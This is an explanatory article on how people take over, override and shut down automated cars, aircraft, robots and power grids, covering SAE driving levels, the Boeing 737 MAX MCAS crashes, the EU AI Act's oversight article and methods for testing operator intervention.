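# How people take over, override and shut down AI-run vehicles, robots and infrastructure

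## What does it mean to control a machine that an AI runs?

Software now steers cars, flies airliners for most of a journey, moves robots around warehouses and adjusts the output of power stations. In most of these settings a person can still take the controls, correct what the machine is doing, or stop it. Research on how people do this comes mainly from human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that developed through work on cockpits and control rooms. Self-driving features have since brought the problems it studies to public roads.

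Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour, steering itself and keeping its distance from the traffic, while the driver reads a message on the dashboard screen. A chime sounds. A lorry ahead has shed part of its load. The car will cover 100 metres in the next three seconds, and in that time the driver has to look up, find the obstacle, work out whether the car is already dealing with it, and then steer, brake or do nothing.

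Whether this driver controls the car depends on what "control" means. Human-factors researchers separate four ideas that everyday speech mixes up. Authority is what a person or a system is permitted to decide. Ability is having the means to do it, including skill, information, tools and time. Responsibility is the duty to see that things go properly, and liability to blame if they do not. Control in the strict sense is actually sensing the situation, selecting an action, carrying it out and adjusting to the result. The driver has full authority, since neither the law nor the car's design forbids turning the wheel. But a person who has just looked up does not yet know what is in the next lane, so for that stretch of road the driver lacks ability and the car is in control.

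Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or have authority over more than they can competently handle (responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability). The most extreme violation is a machine that does the whole task while a person keeps all the responsibility. Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, the automation could take over in an emergency when a human couldn't react fast enough, but the driver could still cancel its action because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to do so. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, dispute the principle behind such laws because they think whether a human must have final authority depends on the context.

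Confusion about who has control is a separate hazard. If the driver believes the car is steering while the software has registered the driver as steering, nobody steers. The opposite error, in which both steer, is usually easier to correct. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates the same four terms to "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about AI.

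### Takeover, override and shutdown

A person can let a running machine continue, take over from it, override it or shut it down. In a takeover, the person takes control from the automation, sometimes after a takeover request, such as the chime in the example. An override replaces or cancels one of the machine's actions while the machine keeps running, as when a driver presses the accelerator to cancel automatic braking. A shutdown ends the machine's operation, either through an emergency stop or an orderly procedure.

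To take over a machine, a person must be able to run it. To override it, they only need to know better on one point. Shutting it down takes the least skill, but it helps only if the machine is safer stopped than running.

The operator is the person who is expected, by design or by law, to supervise the machine and intervene. Drivers, pilots, control-room engineers and the remote staff who monitor driverless taxis are all operators. Passengers, bystanders and firefighters are not. They may also urgently need a machine to stop or get out of the way, but machines are often designed to give them much less authority to make that happen.

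### Who watches the road, and who must respond

The work of driving a car is usually divided using a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels describe who performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them. SAE International's *J3016* (2018) defines the levels in detail, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) revised those definitions.

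| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who watches the road | Who must respond if the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, immediately |
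| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, within set conditions | System | Person at the wheel, on a takeover request or an evident vehicle fault |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Drives, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Drives, without set conditions | System | System |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. In a 2021 interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering about the revision, representatives of the standard spoke of drawing "a very bright line" there and rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, a person who has to pay attention is still driving, however much the car assists.

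At Level 3, the person at the wheel does not have to monitor the road, and so has no duty to spot an object that a working system has missed, but must stay "receptive". SAE International compares this to noticing a telephone ring without having watched it. After a takeover request, the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". That phrase does not settle how long people need, which has to be measured in experiments on takeover time. Under ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of the standard, the car may simply stop in its lane if the person never responds. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must manage its own failures, and the designer may rule out any takeover by the occupant in order to reduce the risk of a crash.

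The levels assign duties without measuring whether anyone can perform them. SAE International says a "role" is what the design expects of a person, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the driver's role "even while s/he is neglecting it". A level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip.

Drivers may not know which role they are in. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of complaints about the scale, including that consumers find only its two ends clear. People take a higher number to mean a more advanced system, although SAE calls the levels "nominal rather than ordinal". In a survey that the paper cites, 92 per cent of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car before the first Level 3 car had reached the European market. Newer Level 2 systems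 that let drivers take their hands off the wheel add to the confusion, because they feel much like Level 3 to the driver.

### What automation leaves to people

A Level 2 driver is doing what engineers call supervisory control. A computer runs the machine from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Control rooms worked this way long before cars did, and the best-known account of the weaknesses of supervisory control, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include handling abnormal situations, which are the hardest.

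Under the same arrangement, operators don't get the practice they need for those moments. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Timing skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge and their running picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information when something is probably wrong with the process.

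Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. And if a plant installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

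Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's research and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't measure how large these effects are in a car or a cockpit. She also recorded a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same could happen to drivers who learn in cars that do most of the steering.

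People can also rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" and "disuse" in a 1997 paper. The cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

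False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the real event is. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 situations, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of hazards but also sounds in 1 per cent of safe situations. Over 10,000 situations, it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably miss the real hazard.

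### Why switching off is not always safe

A person can take their time reading a computer's written answer and then discard it, but a moving machine keeps acting while a person decides, and its effects can't be discarded. The car in the example travels 100 metres in the three seconds its driver spends deciding, then takes roughly another 80 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. If it hits someone, no later correction can reverse the injury.

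Some failures happen too fast for a person to decide what to do. Bainbridge argued that manual shutdown can work if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they find out what is happening. When a failure develops within a few seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

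Even when there is time to stop a machine, stopping it may be the wrong choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-driven robots, points out that no single response is safe for every machine. A robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person can cause harm if it stops immediately.

Road-vehicle engineers deal with this through the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt where it is. Despite its name, the condition does not guarantee minimal risk. In January 2020 BSI defined it as one in which the likelihood of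 a collision "is minimised", but by June it had changed this to a stopped condition that serves to "reduce the risk". A car stopped in a live motorway lane can meet that definition and still be in the path of a lorry. United Nations guidance on automated driving, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, but how to get there depends on the situation and the vehicle's capabilities.

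An aircraft cannot safely stop in mid-flight. When pilots disconnect the autopilot, they or another system must fly the aircraft until it lands, so switching off the automation also means taking over from it.

In a power grid, supply has to match demand continuously, and cutting off one line or power station shifts its load on to others. A complete shutdown may protect equipment, but it leaves homes, water pumps and traffic lights without mains power until engineers bring the network back in stages. An emergency stop button therefore doesn't suit a grid, or an airliner, because stopping either one can do harm. Operators who distrust the grid's control software may instead want to switch off only the software, which is possible only if enough of them still know how to run the grid without it.

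### Learned AI and older automation

Much of the evidence on human intervention comes from conventional automation, in which engineers write the rules. Ordinary cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed with the set speed and adjusts the engine. In a learned system, training on large amounts of data shapes the behaviour, so nobody writes the rule that a neural network uses to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow. Many current machines combine the two, with learned perception feeding conventional controllers.

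The older evidence still matters because people's attention lapses and their unused skills fade whatever kind of software is running. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* names late detection and operators who lack the information, time or authority to act as reasons why human intervention protects robots only to a limited degree. Most of these problems also affected the operators Bainbridge described.

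The evidence carries over less well where it assumes that operators can learn the machine's limits. A manual can list the speed below which a cruise control stops working, but it is much harder to specify where learned perception will fail, because errors can appear when conditions differ from the training data in ways that no person would notice, and a software update may change where it fails. Bainbridge argued that people can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods and at a rate that people can follow. Large neural networks generally do not meet that condition. Conventional autopilots have also confused many pilots, so the difference is one of degree, but it suggests that training that works for rule-based machines may prepare people less well to supervise learned ones.

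Findings about cars need similar care when applied to general-purpose robots. The same survey calls driving an incomplete analogy because these robots have to interpret open-ended instructions and handle objects whose weight or fragility they cannot know in advance. A driver knows what the car is supposed to be doing, but the supervisor of a household robot may have to work out what it is attempting before deciding whether to stop it.

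## What do designs assume the operator will notice, know and do?

Manufacturers and regulators often rely on a person to correct the automation's mistakes. When they do, they assume that seven conditions will hold at once.

| Condition | An example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The operator is present | A control-room engineer has left the desk |
| The operator is attentive | A driver is reading a message while the car steers |
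| The operator sees the problem | The important alarm sounds among a dozen others |
| The operator understands it | A driver takes an unwanted swerve for a planned lane change |
| The operator knows which action works | A pilot keeps correcting the aircraft's pitch without switching off the system that keeps changing it |
| The operator has the authority to act | A company rule requires a supervisor's approval before anyone stops the machine |
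| The operator has enough time | The car reaches the obstacle before the driver reaches the brake |

Designers easily treat the third and fourth conditions as one. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that people may not perceive or understand a signal that a display shows, especially when other signals compete with it. They can't respond to a situation until they have made sense of it, and if they must respond quickly, they have to recognise the pattern even more quickly. The paper draws its design guidance from 120 articles and practitioners' comments, and does not measure how often each step fails.

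### How the chances combine

The design or the company's rules usually settle the operator's authority in advance, but the other six conditions depend on the person and the day. If each of the six held in 95 per cent of emergencies, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 74 per cent (0.95⁶), and the operator would fail in about one emergency in four. For the operator to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99.1 per cent of the time.

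The steps are rarely independent. A tired driver is more likely to look away, miss the obstacle and brake late. If each of the six steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance of complete success is between 70 per cent, if no two failures ever coincide, and 95 per cent, if they always do. Dependence can therefore raise the overall figure above the 74 per cent expected from independent steps, but it also concentrates failures in particular people and emergencies, where a second safeguard may fail as well.

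In a hypothetical system, nine emergencies out of ten are clear, and the operator gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. The tenth is confusing, and the success rate for each step drops to 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent. The operator succeeds in 85 per cent of all emergencies but in only 4 per cent of the confusing ones. A second operator with the same abilities helps less than one would expect, because both usually fail in the confusing emergencies. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 2 per cent of all emergencies, but here both fail in more than 9 per cent.

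### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing generally prefers to give pilots final authority, and the two pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX could fully overrule its automation. Two of these aircraft nevertheless crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares what the pilots did with what Boeing had expected them to do.

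Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

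Pilots could override this movement, stopping or reversing it with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. To stop MCAS for good, the crew had to use two cutout switches on the control stand. These also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser, so they then had to adjust it by hand.

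The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A single faulty sensor could therefore set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots switched it off, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains.

#### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions, which it used for all its models and which followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It assumed that pilots would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure. It also assumed that this would take no exceptional skill or strength, that pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the control column, and that they would follow the procedures they had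 memorised in training. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected pilots to recognise a "runaway stabilizer", a fault that 737 crews already had a procedure for, and to use the cutout switches.

"Immediately" meant within four seconds, the time in which federal guidelines assume pilots will respond to this condition, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's (2020) summary of its findings. Boeing decided that pilots could respond that quickly, which was one of the factors that led it to rate the failure as "major", according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The scale has two worse ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

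The rating determined how much protection the engineers had to build in, and a "major" failure did not require redundant features, such as using both sensors. Boeing's confidence in the pilots therefore helped justify leaving out a check that could have prevented the emergency. On both accident flights the two sensors disagreed widely, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second.

Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". According to CBS News, six internal reports recorded the result over several years, but neither the FAA nor the airlines heard about it. One slow response doesn't show how many pilots would be slow, but this one came from a test pilot, before Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser further. Boeing has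 since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the safety of MCAS after expanding it in 2016. Aviation Week reported that the company did not re-run its safety assessments on the new version. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

#### What pilots knew and what the simulator left out

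Good Morning America reported that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. According to the House report, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing feared that emphasising MCAS as a "new function" would lead to higher costs and more demanding certification and training. In 2013 a Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf agreed that the company should not emphasise it that way.

Boeing could argue that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS. A pilot who sees the stabiliser moving by itself can switch it off without knowing what is moving it. Boeing told the NTSB that it had used simulators to test how pilots responded to this movement, whatever the cause. Engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them and the nose dropping, and could feel the control column getting heavier. The tests were a fair check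 of whether pilots can handle a stabiliser that moves by itself when nothing else is wrong.

In flight, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing's tests did not simulate any of these warnings, and the safety assessment the NTSB reviewed did not cover them. The same fault therefore created the danger and made it harder to recognise, and estimating each step separately will miss that kind of dependence.

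Some people at Boeing saw parts of the problem. In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his own adjustments, and the same engineer recommended a closer look. When another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in the accidents. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

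#### Three crews with the same fault

The day before the first accident, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same false reading. They countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain cut the stabiliser's power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Boeing was right that pilots could recognise the fault without being told about MCAS, but this crew did not recognise it immediately.

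On the next flight, Lion Air 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots kept countering it, which worked temporarily but did not end the problem, and they failed to counter the last few movements fully. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a false reading and tell pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches soon after the second nose-down movement and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim adjustments, which were possible only if the switches were back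 on. Five seconds later the automatic system pushed the nose down again, and the crew did not recover. All 157 people on board died. Knowing the correct action was evidently not enough, because the aircraft's state when the crew took that action also mattered.

All three crews were present, attentive and free to switch the system off, but none responded as Boeing had assumed. They differed in how soon they understood the problem, whether they found the lasting fix, and how much time and strength they had left when they did. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and it acknowledged that training, operations and the pilots' earlier experience can also affect how people respond.

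#### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first was to make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of all the alerts that might accompany the failure, and then change the design, procedures or training where needed. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require the same for other airliners it certifies and to notify foreign regulators. It called for reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations were to set standards for diagnostic tools that show a crew which action matters most when many alerts go off together, and then to require aircraft to have such tools.

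A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, had already judged the existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) still includes among its challenges that traditional methods of assessing failures "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance". It adds that designers find it hard to anticipate the variety of pilots and conditions in real operations. Under the framework, manufacturers are responsible for designing a system that is safe with the pilot behaviour they expect, and should consider that pilots' skills may fade. The framework sets out principles but no test that would show whether a manufacturer's expectations are correct.

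### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written expectations about the operator into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components used in running road traffic and electricity, gas and water supplies.

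Under the article, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
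- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Together, the two articles cover most of the seven conditions. They require understanding, knowledge and authority, and the reference to a safe state covers machines that can do harm by stopping. Time is the obvious gap. Article 14 sets no time budget and no minimum success rate for overseers. A grid operator could have a well-labelled stop control, a good manual and full authority to act, but only two seconds to prevent a fault from spreading. The duty to keep people aware of over-reliance is also weaker than it looks, because someone can know about the tendency and still over-rely on the system.

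Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending regulation that entered into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 14 is in Section 2.

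The article will apply only indirectly to many of the machines that people might want to stop. The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the laws of their own sectors, and the 2026 amendment did the same for machinery, including industrial robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and that these additions should apply by 2 August 2028.

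### How to test whether people can intervene

A manufacturer can test its assumptions by causing failures and watching what people do. Engineers and test pilots know the machine well and expect it to fail, so their results in these tests probably show the best that anyone will manage. A test of a car feature should use ordinary drivers of different ages, with no more instruction than a buyer would get, and preferably include some who have used the feature long enough to trust it.

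Participants in a test should not know that a failure is coming. People who have just been told that the car may need their help will watch the road more closely than people who have made many uneventful trips, so a test with a warning measures only the steps after noticing. Surprise failures on public roads would be dangerous, so testers have to use simulators or closed tracks, where people know they are unlikely to get hurt. A simulated failure should also come with everything that would accompany a real one, including misleading alarms.

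An average response time can hide the drivers who respond too late. Suppose the time budget is six seconds, and nine drivers out of ten respond in three seconds while the tenth takes thirteen. The average is four seconds, which is within the budget, but one driver in ten crashes. A useful report gives the slowest responses and counts the people who never responded, since leaving them out makes the average look better.

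The number of trials limits what a test can show. Suppose that a manufacturer wants to claim that people fail to intervene less than 5 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

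So the manufacturer needs 59 trials in a row without a failure. The same calculation gives 299 trials for a failure rate below 1 per cent and 2,995 for one below 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the failure rate gives roughly the number needed. If all 20 participants in a demonstration succeed, the failure rate could still be nearly 14 per cent.

These figures assume that no one fails. If one person fails, the 5 per cent claim requires 93 trials instead of 59, and the 1 per cent claim requires 473 instead of 299. Even a design with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would get through 59 trials without a failure only about 55 per cent of the time, so a manufacturer with a good design has reason to plan a larger study.

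The same arithmetic also applies to response times. If testers time 59 people chosen at random, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the population would respond within the slowest time recorded. That slowest time is more useful than the average to a designer setting a time budget.

All of this depends on the trials being independent and the participants resembling the people who will use the machine. Showing ten failures to each of six drivers does not produce 60 independent trials, because after the first failure the driver expects another. Since a person can be surprised only once or twice, supporting a claim of less than 1 per cent takes close to 299 different people. Results from company test drivers alone cannot be applied to other drivers.

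## Who has the last word when the operator and the machine disagree?

Even an operator who notices a problem in time may disagree with the software about what to do, so the design has to determine whose command takes effect. Neither side should always have the last word, because a pilot may be unconscious or a program may be relying on a broken sensor. Engineers have six main ways to assign this authority.

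| Arrangement | What happens in a disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Nothing changes unless the operator acts | A warning that an airliner is too close to the ground |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The machine goes ahead unless the operator cancels in time | An emergency landing system with a countdown |
| The machine acts but yields to any input | The operator's input takes effect at once | Cruise control that cuts out when the driver brakes |
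| The machine resists through soft limits | The operator prevails by pushing harder | Boeing's protection against extreme manoeuvres |
| The machine enforces hard limits | The machine prevails at the limit | Airbus's protection against extreme manoeuvres |
| The machine acts alone for a moment, then returns control | The machine prevails for a few seconds | A fighter jet that pulls up before it hits the ground |

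When a ground-proximity warning sounds, the pilots must make the aircraft climb themselves. Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, described a sharp decline, after these warnings came into use in 1975, in accidents in which crews flew a working airliner into the ground. Warnings can therefore save many lives without taking any authority from the crew, but they can't help a pilot who has passed out.

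Under a veto arrangement, the machine acts unless someone objects. This protects people who cannot respond, but those who are distracted may get an action they did not want. That risk depends largely on how long they have to object. Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot, allows two minutes to cancel if it activated automatically. If someone pressed its button, it allows ten seconds at most, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024).

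An operator may not notice when a machine has yielded control. In 1994 the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his children sit at the controls, and one of them pushed against the autopilot for 30 seconds. The autopilot gave up control of the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, but kept control of everything else. The only signal was a silent light, and the pilots, who were used to audible warnings in Russian aircraft, apparently missed it. The aircraft stalled, dived and crashed, killing everyone on board. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a UK government article from 2019, reports a later conclusion that the pilots could have avoided the crash by letting go of the controls and re-engaging the autopilot.

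### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

Advice can also fail when it comes from two sources. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are about to collide, TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots do the flying.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height above Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS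 had ordered. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had full authority over their aircraft but no clear rule on whether to follow the air traffic controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

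This rule gives the machine priority over the controller because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft directly, so each order is safe only if the other crew also obeys. A pilot who ignores an order, even for a sensible reason, can create a collision course although the other pilot responds correctly. In flight-simulator experiments with a modified version of TCAS, pilots often departed from its commands because they judged the danger by their own criteria, and they lost safe separation more often as a result.

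The danger arose because TCAS and the controller each gave orders without any information about the other's. The planes would probably have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level and only the Tupolev had descended, as the controller intended. The accident therefore does not show that software generally judges better than people.

### Airbus, Boeing and the pilots

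Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Airbus and Boeing both use software to keep pilots inside it, but they differ on what should happen when a pilot tries to go past it. *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) describes Airbus's limits as hard, meaning the aircraft will not leave the envelope however the pilot moves the controls. Boeing's limits are soft, so the controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge, but a pilot who keeps pushing can go past it.

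The case for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can't judge the aircraft's limits precisely. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the software will deliver the steepest climb the aircraft can safely manage. Without that protection, the pilot might pull too hard and stall, or hold back for fear of stalling and hit the mountain.

Boeing holds that the crew is responsible for the flight's safety and that automation should assist pilots without replacing them. Designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot who is about to hit a mountain may reasonably prefer damaging the wings to crashing. A hard limit rules out that choice, while a soft limit allows it but requires extra force on the controls, so pilots are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

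Two accidents show how pilots can lose an aircraft's automatic protections. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330, flight 447, received corrupted airspeed data over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. The first officer's inputs then stalled the aircraft. The crew did not realise it had stalled, and the two pilots made conflicting inputs on separate sidesticks as it fell at 10,000 feet a minute. In 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that would not stop the aircraft from getting too slow. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco. US investigators found that neither Boeing's manuals nor the airline's fully explained the system.

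So the crew may have more authority than they realise. Pilots who have long relied on a hard limit may be especially unprepared to fly without it, although one accident isn't enough to show that.

Brennan and Li looked for a difference between the two philosophies in 188 incident reports that crews had submitted to a confidential NASA database, half about Airbus aircraft and half about Boeing aircraft. Of the 106 events that began with an automation problem, 61 occurred on Airbus aircraft and 45 on Boeing aircraft, but the researchers found no evidence that either philosophy had harmed crews. The study could easily have missed a difference, because only 40 of the events involved an unsafe act by the crew. It also cannot give accident rates, because the reports were voluntary and the researchers picked an equal number for each manufacturer.

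Pilots' opinions don't settle the question either. According to Brennan and Li, pilots tend to favour the aircraft they fly, and in a 1995 survey of Airbus, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas pilots, only the Airbus pilots favoured hard limits.

The position of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) fits soft limits better. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) calls for pilots to have final authority over the flight path and to be able to "take over full control when desired". IFALPA also wants pilots to be able to undo an automatic change they think is wrong, and to switch off a malfunctioning system completely through a simple, intuitive procedure. It says taking control should never require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

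IFALPA represents pilots and, as one would expect, defends their authority. To help pilots use that authority, it also wants the cockpit to show clearly which level of automation is active and when it has changed, and pilots to learn enough about the design to avoid surprises. The crews of the A310, the A330 and the 777 all needed that information.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control to prevent these crashes. It uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict a crash. It intervenes only at the last moment, to give a conscious pilot every chance to act first. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of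 gravity and returns control to the pilot.

Waiting until the last moment also keeps pilots from switching the system off. They tend to do that if it keeps pulling up when they are in no danger, so avoiding collisions is the lowest of its three main priorities, according to an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project. If the system can't confirm that there is a danger or that its action will help, it does nothing. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds that the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or lead to uncontrollable flight, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

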